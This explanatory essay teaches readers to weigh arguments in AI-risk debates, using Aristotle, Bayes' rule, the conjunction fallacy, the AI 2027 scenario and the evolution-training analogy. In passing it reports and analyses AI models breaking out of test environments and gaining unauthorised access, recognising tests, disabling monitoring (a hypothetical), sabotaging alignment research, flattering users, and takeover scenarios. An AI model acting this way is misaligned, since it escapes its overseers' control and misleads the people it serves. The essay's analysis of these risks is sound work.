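# Telling Persuasive Writing from Sound Argument in Debates about AI Risk

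## What separates an argument from persuasive writing

The debate over whether advanced artificial intelligence (AI) endangers humanity takes place in research papers, resignation posts, open letters, stories, newsletters and books. Much of this writing is persuasive. To judge whether it is also right, a reader has to separate the reasons in a text from the features that would make almost any conclusion easier to accept. Philosophers have studied how to do this since antiquity, and their methods are simple enough to use on a social media post.

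The matter became urgent on 8 September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned as a researcher at the AI company Anthropic and wrote in one such post that Anthropic and its rival OpenAI were "gambling with our lives" (Huamani, *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*, 2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on making AI systems pursue the aims their makers intend, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet, according to Stanciuc's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026). The columnist Andrew Sharp thought the whole conversation absurd and wrote in *Some of All Fears* (2026) that "some people are just crazy".

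The post passed 100 million views within days. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, compares it with Jan Leike's nearly identical post on leaving OpenAI in May 2024, which drew 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's on leaving Anthropic in February 2026, which drew about 1 million. Lichtenberg attributes much of the difference to timing, since the American public had turned against data centres, and to an availability cascade, Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's term for a belief coming to seem plausible because people keep hearing it. A cascade can spread true warnings as well as false ones. Much the same warning drew about sixteen times as many views in 2026 as in 2024, so the size of its audience is a poor guide to its merit.

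Coxon's position as an insider also did little to settle the question. In an interview for Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He feared that it would, because companies cut corners when they are under pressure to race. That is a forecast, and outsiders can examine the reasons for it.

### The case for catastrophic risk and the case against

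Here, "the concerned" are people who think there is a substantial probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe (human extinction or a comparable permanent disaster), and "the sceptical" are people who think that probability is very small.

People worried about AI risk argue roughly as follows. Several companies are trying to build systems that surpass people at most intellectual work, including designing better AI. Each system could then help build a more capable one, a process known as recursive self-improvement. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic researcher’s resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion* (2026) gives this as Coxon's reason for leaving. Nobody has a proven way to make such systems share human aims or accept correction. In summer 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that their models had broken out of test environments and gained unauthorised access to real computers.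 Models also now often recognise when someone is testing them, which makes good test results harder to trust. Competition rewards companies that skip precautions. A system with superhuman hacking skill and its own resources might be impossible to stop, and a failure on that scale would leave no chance to try again. This case appears in resignation posts, technical papers, the scenario *AI 2027*, the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and open letters. In one such letter, from July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" development.

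Sceptics reply that skill at a computer is a long way from power over the world. They argue that biological weapons are very hard to make, a nuclear launch needs the cooperation of several people, and large banks keep offline backups. AI systems may never form malicious aims of their own, and if something did go wrong, people would use technology themselves to limit the damage. On this view, forecasts of extinction assume that humans will stand by helplessly, and are too vague for anyone to prove wrong. Sceptics can also draw on *My response to AI 2027* (2025), in which Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, argues that defences will improve too. He suggests that cleaner air could cut the transmission of airborne disease by a factor of 4, immediate warning of infection by a factor of 3, and a crude boost to the immune system by a factor of 1.5, for a combined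 factor of 18. Sceptics make their case mostly in newsletters, blog posts, podcasts and replies to particular warnings.

### Premises, conclusions and the support between them

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Argument and Argumentation* (2021) defines an argument as a structure in which some parts, the premises, offer support to another part, the conclusion. "AI models have broken out of their test environments, so their makers should test them on isolated machines" has one premise before the comma and a conclusion after it. The definition does not depend on wording, so a novelist and an engineer could make the same argument in different words.

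A deductive argument is valid if its premises could not all be true while its conclusion was false. Take this one:

1. Any AI system that can outwit all its overseers will escape their control.
2. Some company will build an AI system that can outwit all its overseers.
3. Therefore some AI system will escape its overseers' control.

Anyone who accepts lines 1 and 2 must accept line 3. But valid arguments are easy to construct, and sceptics can offer one too: only living things have goals, no AI system is alive, therefore no AI system has goals. Whether either argument is sound depends on premises that its opponents reject.

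A sound argument is valid and has true premises, so its conclusion is also true. For example, a test environment that a model breaks out of has failed to contain it, and models broke out of test environments in summer 2026, so some test environments failed to contain the models in them. Both sides can accept this argument, but it falls far short of showing that AI will cause human extinction. Writers are often tempted to fill the gap with an invalid inference, such as arguing that if AI were about to escape human control, models would break out of their tests, and models have broken out of their tests, so AI is about to escape human control. This conclusion does not follow, just as it does not follow that the Earth is a basketball because both are round, an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness*. The same entry notes that a bad argument can have a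 true conclusion, so refuting one argument for a claim does not refute the claim.

Most arguments about the future of AI are inductive and do not aim at this kind of proof. Their premises, if true, make the conclusion more probable without guaranteeing it. Suppose a company's last five models could each finish longer programming tasks than the one before. That strongly supports the claim that the sixth will do better again, but it gives much weaker support to the claim that the fifteenth will run the company. New information can also weaken an inductive argument, whereas no added premise can make a valid deduction invalid. If we learned that the company had run out of computer chips, for example, we would have less reason to expect the sixth model to do better.

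A demand for action needs more than factual support. Kock and Lantz (2023), in *Rhetorical Argumentation*, point out that a practical argument ends in a proposal, and a proposal is neither true nor false. Reasonable people may give different weight to the same reason. A reader can use evidence to check the claim that advanced AI will be hard to control. Whether governments should slow its development depends on that claim and on how much the reader values what would be lost by delaying.

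### Character, emotion and reasoning

Aristotle's *Rhetoric*, the oldest surviving systematic account of how speech persuades, names three means of persuasion that a speaker can build into a speech: the speaker's character, the audience's state of mind, and proof or apparent proof.

Speakers persuade by character when they seem competent, decent and well disposed towards their audience. Coxon did so when he told Axios that he had left Anthropic before any of his shares vested. The remark removes one reason to suspect him, but it doesn't support the claim that a superhuman system would escape control. Sharp attacks the character of others when he describes today's AI leaders as "jittery and off-putting". A few paragraphs later he gives reasons about launch procedures and bank backups, which readers can check and accept even if they reject the insult.

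Emotional appeals can involve reasoning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aristotle's Rhetoric* explains that Aristotle ties each emotion to what a person believes. People grow angry when they believe that someone has slighted them, or someone close to them, without justification. A speaker who wants to anger an audience therefore has to convince it that a slight took place, which is a factual claim. The phrase "gambling with our lives" works in the same way. It stirs fear and resentment through the claim that a few companies are imposing a serious risk on everyone else, and a reader can ask for evidence of that claim. Aristotle objected to appeals that have nothing to do with the subject. He compared stirring a juror's pity or anger in that way to bending a ruler before measuring with it.

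Even reasoning, seemingly the safe one of the three, can persuade without being sound, as Aristotle's phrase "apparent proof" implies. A fallacy that nobody notices persuades as well as a real demonstration. Numbered premises, equations and charts can be rhetorical devices, that is, features that make a text more persuasive whether or not its argument is good. A dry report may contain a table of risk levels without explaining where they came from. A gripping story may also have research behind it. In Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger who worked on *AI 2027*, maintains that its research supplements make it more than a "cool story".

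Aristotle also thought that honest people need rhetoric, because a public audience cannot follow an expert's demonstration and the expert has to start from what the audience already believes. In his view, people who defend the truth in court and lose because they spoke badly have themselves to blame. Vividness therefore counts neither for nor against a text, and readers need another way to judge it.

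### Would it work as well for a false conclusion?

Alexander's 2017 Slate Star Codex essay *Guided By The Beauty Of Our Weapons* judges a method of persuasion by whether it works better for true conclusions than for false ones. He was answering writers who had concluded that facts no longer persuade and that defenders of the truth should turn to stories, documentaries and emotional appeals. Alexander replied that a health agency can film the story of a smoker who got lung cancer, but a tobacco company can film a man who got cancer from asbestos and recovered thanks to research the company paid for. If the film-makers are equally good, both films will convince. He calls such a method symmetric because it works about as well for false conclusions as for true ones, and says people who rely on it can at best "win by coincidence". His main example of an asymmetric method, one that works better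 for true conclusions, is careful debate between people who want to find out who is right, though he admits that the ideal conditions for it may never occur.

Readers can test a rhetorical device by asking whether it would persuade equally well if the conclusion were false. A writer can call alarmed people crazy, or end a book with a harrowing chapter, whether or not the alarm is justified.

Bayes' rule, the rule in probability theory for revising a belief in the light of evidence, turns the question into arithmetic. In the form that the University of Dundee's *Bayes’ rule* sets out, it reads:

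posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds a person gives a claim before seeing the evidence, and the posterior odds are the odds they should give it afterwards. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. A perfectly symmetric device, which is equally likely to appear whether the claim is true or false, has a ratio of 1 and leaves the odds unchanged.

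Suppose the claim is that a new AI model would disable its monitoring software if it got the chance, and that a reader starts with odds of 1 to 4, a probability of 20%. The reader comes across a moving passage by someone who fears that the claim is true. An able and frightened writer would produce much the same passage either way. The reader then learns of a test that catches 80% of models that would disable their monitoring and wrongly flags 20% of those that would not. The new model failed it. With these invented figures, each piece of evidence taken alone has the following effect:

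| Evidence | Probability if the claim is true | Probability if it is false | Likelihood ratio | Reader's new probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving passage | 90% | 85% | 1.06 | 21% |
| Failed test | 80% | 20% | 4 | 50% |

A pass on the test would have lowered the reader's estimate from 20% to about 6%, which reading the passage could not have done.

A reader who began at 1% would end near 4% after seeing evidence with a ratio of 4, and so would still find the claim unlikely. A lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare gives a more extreme example. Only one person in 15,000 has a certain rare condition, so a sign that is ten times as common among people with the condition still leaves the odds at about 1 in 1,500. Two people can therefore agree on how strong a piece of evidence is and still disagree about AI, because they began with very different probabilities.

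Facts can become symmetric too, if a writer chooses which ones to report. A writer might look through twenty independent tests of the kind just described and report only one that the model failed. A harmless model would fail at least one of the twenty about 99% of the time, so the report, though accurate, has a likelihood ratio barely above 1. Tobacco companies did something similar when they funded sound research into causes of disease other than smoking. To judge a striking result, whether alarming or reassuring, a reader needs to know how many other results the writer left out.

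### When emotion carries information

Readers who used the test to discard everything that moved them would lose some useful arguments and questions. Alexander grants that a person who says "a fascist killed my brother" and draws the obvious conclusion is compressing an argument from one death to what fascists tend to do. Emotion also directs attention, whereas Bayes' rule can only revise the odds of claims a person is already considering. A story about a hospital that loses its records in an attack run by AI may first lead a reader to ask whether hospitals keep offline backups. The story has a likelihood ratio close to 1, so it should barely change the reader's odds, but the answer about backups may change them more.

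Once a harm has caught the reader's attention, the test helps the reader identify the belief the emotion depends on and look for evidence that would be less likely if that belief were false. It doesn't help decide which harms deserve attention, and both sides can use emotional examples to influence that choice. Sceptics of AI risk, for instance, can describe a patient who dies waiting for a drug that faster AI research would have found. A likelihood ratio also doesn't measure how bad an outcome would be, so someone who thinks a catastrophe is improbable may still want precautions against it.

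The other difficulty is estimating the probabilities. A laboratory can estimate how often its test flags harmless models by running it on many of them, but nobody can do the same for civilisations that build superhuman AI. When models break out of a test environment, people worried about AI risk may judge this several times more likely in a world that is losing control of AI than in one that is not. Sharp, who calls the consequences of one such incident "exceptionally limited", would presumably put the ratio much nearer to 1. Applying the rule doesn't settle who is right, but it narrows the disagreement to how often such breakouts would happen even if AI were going to stay under control, which both sides can investigate.

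## How stories make a future seem more likely

A scenario is a detailed story of one way the future might go. Adding detail tends to make a scenario more convincing, but makes the whole story less likely to come true.

Suppose one forecaster predicts a major power cut in a European capital within five years. Another predicts that within five years an AI system will escape from its developer, break into a grid operator's computers and cause a major power cut in a European capital. The longer prediction is easier to picture because it supplies a cause. But it can come true only if the shorter one does too, and the shorter one would also come true if a storm or a failed transformer caused the power cut. The longer prediction therefore can't be more probable.

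For any events A and B, the rule is:

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A)

The last term is the probability that B happens if A does. It is never more than 1, so adding B never makes the story more likely. In a story with many steps, these probabilities multiply. If each of ten steps is 90% likely given the ones before it, the whole story has a probability of 0.9 to the power of 10, or about 35%. With twenty such steps, it is about 12%. A reader who takes the steps one at a time will find each reasonable, and may finish thinking the whole story is about as likely as a typical step. The same multiplication applies to the premises of a formal argument.

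The condition "given the ones before it" matters because early events in a story often make later ones more likely. Someone might give AI a 30% chance of taking over most AI research this decade, but a 90% chance if it has already taken over programming. A critic who multiplied by 30% instead of 90% at that step would make the story look much less likely than it is.

### Experiments on detail and imagination

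In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman (1983) coined the term "conjunction fallacy" for judging a combination of events more probable than one of its parts. In July 1982 they questioned 115 professional analysts at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. Some estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983, while others estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two powers would suspend relations. The geometric mean of the estimates was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the invasion and suspension together. Each analyst saw only one version, so nobody knowingly ranked the combination higher. The invasion gave the second group a reason for the suspension that the first group had to think of for themselves.

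Tversky and Kahneman's best-known example is about Linda, an outspoken young woman who cares about social justice. Of 142 students, 85% thought she was more likely to be a bank teller active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller. Many researchers have reproduced this result, but they disagree about what it means, because some students may take "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who is not a feminist. That reading can't explain the Poland result, because nobody there compared two options.

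The wording of a question also makes a large difference to how people judge likelihood. When Tversky and Kahneman asked what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one, 65% of respondents gave the second group the higher figure. When the questions instead asked how many of 100 men fell into each group, only 25% did. Readers of a scenario can use the same method by picturing 100 possible futures and asking how many include the entire story.

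Just imagining an event can make it seem more likely. In *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, Carroll (1978) asked people before the 1976 American presidential election to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined Carter winning then thought he was more likely to win than those who imagined Ford winning did.

The effect can reverse when an event is hard to picture. In *Imagining Can Heighten or Lower the Perceived Likelihood of Contracting a Disease*, Sherman and colleagues (1985) asked students to imagine catching an invented illness. Imagining familiar symptoms such as headaches made the illness seem more likely, while imagining obscure ones such as an inflamed liver made it seem less likely. People may therefore give too little weight to a danger they can't easily picture, which is one reason that people worried about AI write stories.

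Stories also affect how closely people check what they read. In *The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives*, Green and Brock (2000) gave readers a story in which a psychiatric patient murders a little girl in a shopping centre. Across experiments with 97, 274 and 258 people, readers who were more absorbed agreed more with beliefs that fitted the story, such as that psychiatric patients need closer supervision. In another experiment, with 69 people, absorbed readers found fewer false notes in the text. Labelling the story as fact or fiction made little difference, so saying that a scenario is only an illustration may not reduce its influence much.

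In the experiment with 258 people, instructions that reduced absorption in the story also reduced agreement, which suggests that absorption partly caused the agreement. Stories typically have a modest effect on beliefs. *Meta-analytic Evidence for the Persuasive Effect of Narratives* (Braddock and Dillard, 2016) pooled 37 studies and found an average correlation of 0.17 between exposure to a story and beliefs that agreed with it.

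Splitting one possibility into several can also inflate people's estimates of how likely it is. Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, found that students put the share of American deaths from natural causes at 58%, while students who estimated heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately gave figures that added up to 73%. But Sloman and colleagues (2004), in *Typical Versus Atypical Unpacking and Superadditive Probability Judgment*, found that listing atypical examples could lower an estimate.

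In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the political psychologist Philip Tetlock asked people to judge how likely Canada was to hold together or break up, before and after they worked through detailed scenarios for each outcome. The outcomes excluded one another, so the probabilities should have added up to 100%. After the exercise they added up to well over 100%, because each story had made its own ending seem more likely. The effect was strongest among the flexible, open-minded experts who did best in Tetlock's other forecasting tests. Considering many possibilities doesn't protect forecasters from this error unless they also check that their probabilities add up to 100%.

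### What *AI 2027* narrates

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) combines a story of this kind with forecasting research. The AI Futures Project, founded by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published it in April 2025. The story follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, whose AI systems speed up its own research. Chinese spies steal one of these systems in February 2027. By March, OpenBrain is running 200,000 copies of a system that programs better than any human. In September, its staff find signs that a newer system, Agent-4, is sabotaging the research meant to keep it under control. A whistleblower tells the *New York Times*, and a committee of officials and executives has to decide whether to slow down while a Chinese rival is two months behind.

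In the ending that the authors thought more likely, the committee continues the race, AI systems come to run the economy and the armed forces, and in 2030 they kill nearly everyone with a biological weapon. In the other ending, the company slows down for a few months and switches to a safer design, and people keep control.

*AI 2027* is full of exact details, such as OpenBrain's net approval rating of −35% and the theft of a model that is copied in about 25 pieces in under two hours. Such figures make the story easier to imagine, but each is almost certain to be wrong. The authors knew this. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, co-author Eli Lifland describes a trade-off between saying vague things that are likely to be true and working out a specific case that probably isn't. For example, the authors had to choose what their AI systems would want, and Lifland recalled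 thinking their choice had perhaps a 10% or 20% chance of being right. He also said that a scenario "feels more pressing or real" than an abstract argument, and that Scott Alexander had rewritten several drafts to make them more engaging.

Lifland had a good reason for including some improbable events. If there is a 3% chance each month of something extraordinary, a writer who always picks the most likely next event will never include one, even though the chance of at least one over three years is about 67%. A story with an individually unlikely event can therefore be more realistic than one in which nothing strange happens.

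The date in the title caused more trouble. When the authors published, they considered 2027 the single most likely year, or mode, for the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do nearly all human intellectual work. Their medians, the dates by which they thought AGI had a 50% chance of having arrived, were later. Suppose, for example, that a forecaster gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving in 2026, 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028, 10% in 2029 and 45% after that or never. The mode is 2027, but the median is 2029, and the chance of AGI by the end of 2027 is only 30%.

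Kokotajlo's median was 2027 when the work began and 2028 by publication. Changing the date in the story would have taken a great deal of rewriting, so the authors kept it. They added a prominent explanation to the website in November 2025. When a reader of the AI Futures Project's blog complained that Kokotajlo had told everyone there was a year left, or maybe two, Kokotajlo called this uncharitable and pointed to the later medians. The reader answered that, for better or worse, 2027 had become the project's claim to fame. Both had a point, since the authors had stated their uncertainty, but many more people see a date in a title than a probability distribution in an appendix.

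### The model behind the date

The story's research supplements cover computing power, security, the goals AI systems might have, when superhuman programming might arrive and how fast progress might be after that. The figures for computing power and the guesses about goals went more or less directly into the story. According to AXRP, the forecasts of dates mostly explained the authors' reasoning and had less influence on the plot. A reader who assumed that a model had generated the timetable would therefore trust the timetable too much.

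In *Timelines Forecast*, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) estimated when a leading company would have a "superhuman coder". They defined this as a system that can do any programming task the company's best engineer can, 30 times faster and cheaply enough to run in large numbers. Their simpler method relies on the time horizon, a measure developed by the research group METR. An AI system's 80% time horizon is the length of task it completes with 80% reliability, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. The longest publicly known 80% horizon in March 2025 was 15 minutes, and they estimated that it was doubling every 4.5 months.

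They gave a 40% to 45% probability to a faster pattern in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. After n doublings, the time elapsed in months is then:

4.5 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) ÷ 0.1 = 45 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ)

Lifland thought a superhuman coder would need a time horizon of about 10 years, while Nikola Jurkovic thought 1.5 months of work would be enough. The table applies the two patterns to those thresholds and leaves out the model's other adjustments.

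| Time horizon needed | Date with steady doublings | Date if each doubling is 10% quicker |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months | December 2028 | August 2027 |
| 10 years | April 2031 | April 2028 |
| Infinite | Never | December 2028 |

The choice of pattern moves Lifland's date by three years. It also determines whether an eighty-fold disagreement about the threshold moves the date by over two years or by eight months. Because Lifland and Jurkovic had few measurements from which to choose a pattern, much of the result came from judgement. They also built a more complicated model and then adjusted for factors outside both models. After these adjustments, Lifland's median was 2030, with an 80% range from 2026 to after 2050. Jurkovic's was 2028, and three professional forecasters had a combined median of 2033.

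### The dispute over the model

In June 2025 a computational physicist who writes as titotal published a long critique of the timeline model. One of the main objections was to the last row of the table. On the faster pattern, the time horizon becomes infinite in the same month however short it was to begin with, even if the AI system could at first manage only a few billionths of a second of work. titotal also showed that several curves fit the past measurements about equally well but lead to very different futures, including one in which superhuman coders never arrive.

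The AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* agrees about the many curves but defends the faster pattern. It measures a task's length by how long the task takes a human, so an AI system that could do everything humans can do, at any length, would have an infinite time horizon. If such a system is possible with a finite amount of progress, the doublings must speed up at some point. This is a reasonable argument that the curve bends eventually, but it does little to show whether the bend had started by 2025 or how sharp it would be.

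They accepted several other criticisms and paid titotal $500. The model assumed that AI would increasingly speed up AI research, and an error in the code exaggerated this. Halfway to a superhuman coder, the model had research going 3.06 times as fast as it would without AI, instead of the intended 1.87. Correcting that error made the median date in the simpler model 9 months later. That and other corrections, many of them prompted by another critic, Peter Johnson, moved Lifland's median in that model from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%.

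A 30% chance of such an event within three years would still be serious, as the authors said. But the story needed no changes when the estimate fell from 55% to 30%, and it read just as well. A reader who judged its likelihood by how convincing it felt would not have noticed the correction.

titotal also argued that the combination of a "compelling short story and seemingly-rigorous research" made the work look sounder than it was. One chart on the website displayed a smooth curve that many readers could have taken for the model's output, although the model had not produced it. The AI Futures Project apologised for the chart but denied overselling the forecast. It pointed out that the introduction calls the scenario "informed by" research and describes the task as impossible. In December 2025 the authors added a warning that the timeline forecast relied substantially on intuitive judgement.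 That warning belonged there from the start, since even a careful reader could have missed how much of the model was guesswork.

Their estimates have since moved in the other direction, toward earlier dates. They now forecast an "automated coder", the point at which a company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for this from late 2029 to mid 2028, and another of the project's updates later in 2026 made the forecasts slightly earlier again. The automated coder is an easier milestone than the superhuman coder, so the new dates are not directly comparable with those of 2025.

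### Is a gripping story a symmetric method?

Two readers of titotal's critique argued about the storytelling itself. One thought gripping stories deserve suspicion by default because they are a symmetric weapon, which works equally well for true and false claims. The other, who had followed *AI 2027* through many drafts, replied that dozens if not hundreds of people had commented on it before publication, often on technical points, and that titotal's critique used worse rhetorical tricks. The first reader answered that anyone who objected to titotal's attempt to lower the scenario's prestige should also object to the publicity campaign that had raised it.

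The finished story is close to symmetric. A writer as good as Alexander could write an equally absorbing account of a future in which AI progress stalls, and titotal wrote a rival scenario, *Slopworld*, in which mediocre AI does the damage. The work behind a story can be asymmetric if reviewers find the weak steps and the authors remove them. Readers can't tell from the prose whether this happened, though, and a review of one part is little evidence that another part is sound. Lifland thought almost none of the people who commented on the scenario had looked at the write-up of the timeline model, where titotal found the errors.

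### What scenarios are good for

Writing a scenario can uncover gaps that a general argument hides. A policy paper can recommend that companies "slow down until AI is safe" without saying who would agree to this or for how long. *AI 2027* has a slowdown ending that depends on a good deal of luck because, according to AXRP, its writers couldn't find a version of international politics that made it seem realistic for the world to have much more than a few months to solve the problem. This is some evidence that a long pause would be hard to arrange, but it is limited because other writers with different views of China and the United States might have found a way.

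Scenarios also commit their writers to claims that other people can check. "AI will transform the economy" is compatible with almost anything, but a month-by-month account can turn out to be clearly wrong. *AI 2027* gave this as one reason for being specific, and offered prizes for rival scenarios. Several competing stories would have helped readers see how many futures fit the same facts. Lifland was disappointed by the response, and said that few of the alternatives were as good as he and his co-authors had hoped.

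Scenarios may have the most practical value as a way to test plans. The AI Futures Project has challenged people with policy proposals to run them through a concrete scenario and see where they fail. Kokotajlo suggests checking whether a plan works only if some major actor behaves against its own incentives, which would count against the plan without ruling it out. Even an improbable scenario can be useful for this, just as a hospital can learn from a fire drill that its back door is locked, even if a fire is unlikely. As one reader of the project's blog added, every scenario also contains assumptions about who has the authority to stop, inspect or overrule whom, and its author should state them.

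Readers can get all of these benefits without believing the story. They go wrong when they use a scenario to help them think and then start to treat it as a prediction.

### Questions to ask of a scenario

To judge a scenario as a forecast, a reader first has to decide which conclusion it is meant to support, because different conclusions depend on different steps. The table treats humans losing control of AI as the conclusion of *AI 2027*'s racing ending. The estimates are the authors' own, and the last column is a judgement about the story's structure.

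| Step in the story | How likely the authors thought it | Does losing control depend on it? |
|---|---|---|
| A superhuman coder arrives in March 2027 | 2027 was among the likeliest years, but most medians were later | No, only the date does |
| AI goes from there to far surpassing humans at everything by December 2027 | Roughly a median guess, and up to five times slower or faster was plausible | Partly, since slower progress leaves time to correct mistakes |
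| AI systems reason in a form that people can't read | They might well still reason in readable English, which would make the story "importantly different and more optimistic" | To a large extent |
| The systems acquire the particular goals described | Perhaps 10% to 20% | No, many other unwanted goals would do |
| The systems kill nearly everyone | Lifland says under 50%, and many co-authors were close to 50% | No, but extinction does |

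The exact goals are the least likely detail in the table, but their improbability barely weakens the conclusion, so a critic who attacked them would be wasting effort. Whether people will be able to read an AI system's reasoning gets far less attention than the date, although more depends on it. A reader who concludes that loss of control would certainly mean extinction has become more confident than the people who wrote the story.

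The probability of an outcome also depends on the other routes that lead to it. Take the ten-step story with a probability of 35%, and suppose it ends with AI in control. If some step fails, as it does in the other 65% of cases, AI might still take control in another way. Someone who gives this a 20% chance should add 13 points, for a total of 48%. Suppose a sceptic thinks each step is only 60% likely. The story's probability drops to 0.6%, but if the chance of another route is still 20%, the total is about 20%, and nearly all of it comes from futures the story doesn't describe. The sceptic would need separate reasons to think those other routes are improbable too.

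Reassuring stories need the same treatment. A future in which companies notice the danger in time, governments agree on limits and nobody cheats also depends on several steps all going right. It has alternatives too, such as AI progress slowing down on its own. Anyone who works through both kinds of story should write down a probability for each outcome and check that the total is no more than 100%.

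## Analogies, parables and human words for machine behaviour

Nobody has seen a superhuman AI, so people who argue about one often reason from familiar things, such as evolution, children, aeroplanes and large companies. Such a comparison can support a conclusion if the two things are alike in the ways that matter to it, but writers usually don't show that they are.

### How an argument from analogy works

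An argument from analogy takes a familiar thing, the source, and a less familiar thing, the target, that share some features, and concludes that the target also has some further feature of the source. In 1785 the Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid suggested that other planets might have inhabitants because, like the Earth, they circle the Sun, receive its light and obey the law of gravitation. Those similarities are real, but life on Earth also depends on liquid water and a mild temperature, and Reid had no evidence that the other planets had either.

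In *Models and Analogies in Science* (1963), the philosopher of science Mary Hesse held that an argument from analogy needs more than similarities between source and target. Within the source, the shared features must also be connected, normally causally, to the further feature being inferred in the target. Paul Bartha builds on this in *By Parallel Reasoning* (2010). He says the arguer must state the connection, give some reason to think it could hold in the target, and check that no known difference removes an essential part of it.

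A reader can test an analogy by naming the relation that is supposed to carry over and then looking for differences that would undermine it. Other differences don't matter. For example, a researcher who tests a drug on mice assumes that mice and humans break it down in the same way. Mice's tails are irrelevant, but the argument fails if mice break the drug down with a liver enzyme that humans lack.

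People can tell a sound analogy from a superficial one when they stop to think. The psychologist Dedre Gentner argued in *Structure-Mapping* (1983) that understanding an analogy means carrying over relations and leaving other features behind. Someone who hears that an atom is like the solar system concludes that electrons circle the nucleus, not that the nucleus is hot and yellow. But the analogies that come to mind first are often poor ones. In *The Roles of Similarity in Transfer* (1993), Gentner, Rattermann and Forbus had people read a set of stories and later gave them new ones. The new stories mostly reminded people of earlier ones with similar characters and objects, even though the same people judged comparisons with the same causal structure to be sounder. An AI model that writes fluent English will likewise remind people of a person, whether or not its behaviour has human causes.

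### Evolution and the training of AI

The best-known analogy in the debate compares AI training with evolution. It is central to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit organisation that wants governments to stop companies from building superhuman AI. Companies train AI models by gradient descent. A computer measures how far a model's output falls short of some target, nudges billions of internal numbers, the parameters, in the direction that would have improved it, and repeats this a vast number of times. Natural selection also makes repeated small changes that improve a result, in its case the number of surviving descendants. The argument runs roughly like this:

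1. Natural selection favoured ancestors who left more descendants.
2. Humans did not end up wanting as many descendants as possible. They ended up with desires that led to descendants in the conditions of the time, such as a liking for sugar and fat.
3. Once humans had the power to change those conditions, they satisfied the same desires in ways that did nothing for reproduction, such as making ice cream.
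4. Gradient descent, like natural selection, favours whatever produces good results during the process.
5. An AI will therefore end up with desires that produced good results in training, and once it has more power it will satisfy them in ways its makers never wanted.

For the analogy to hold, it must be true in both cases that selection by results can't distinguish between two desires that lead to the same behaviour. When sweet food was mostly ripe fruit, an ancestor who liked sugar would have eaten much the same meals as one who wanted nourishment.

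In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) reply that the resemblance between evolution and gradient descent is shallow, and complain that nobody could test the book's theory. The three founded Mechanize, a company working to automate human jobs. They point out that natural selection can change only the genome, which holds far less information than the brain and nothing that a person learns in life, while gradient descent changes every parameter of the network that produces the behaviour. They liken evolution to training a program that then trains a network of its own. Unpredictable quirks in that second network would be unsurprising, they say, but would be little evidence about a network that engineers train directly.

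The difference is real, but whether it undermines the analogy depends on why humans ended up liking sugar instead of wanting descendants. One possibility is that the genome was too crude to specify anything more exact, a limitation gradient descent doesn't have. Another is that the two desires led to the same behaviour in ancestral conditions, so selection could not favour one over the other. Control over every parameter doesn't solve that problem, because the training score gives no basis for choosing between two settings that score equally well.

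An experiment with a simple video game shows that the second problem can arise without a genome. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco and colleagues used gradient descent to train a network to reach a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the network often ran past it to the right-hand end. The failures became rarer once they also moved the coin in a small share of the training levels. We can infer little from a toy game about how often large models go wrong like this, but the result gives both sides some support, because it shows that direct training can instil the wrong aim and that more varied training can reduce the problem.

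The disagreement is then about whether training can cover the situations that matter. Yudkowsky and Soares think it can't, because nobody can safely put a model in a position to overpower humanity and see what it does. Barnett and colleagues answer that millions of people use AI every day in situations that never appeared in its training, and rarely if ever catch it plotting to kill everyone. S.K., a user of the forum LessWrong who replied to their essay paragraph by paragraph, objects that no current model could survive without people, so a plot would gain it nothing. This objection weakens the reassurance but isn't evidence of danger. S.K. gives a better example with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that became a flatterer because its training rewarded flattery, although OpenAI's published rules for its models forbid it. OpenAI had rewarded something slightly different from what it wanted, though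 it did notice the fault.

Yudkowsky and Soares go much further than line 5, writing that a mature AI's preferences will be "practically impossible to predict, and vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own". One precedent can show that a selection process may produce unintended desires, but to show that acceptable desires are vanishingly unlikely, they also need premises about how many kinds of desire would fit the training and how few of those would leave room for people.

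### The critics' own analogies

Barnett and colleagues think human learning is the better comparison because, like the training of a model, it directly changes the connections that produce behaviour. They write that someone raised in a culture where everyone considers it immoral to lend money at interest will reliably come to think so too. By this analogy, directly training a model would also give it the values it was trained on.

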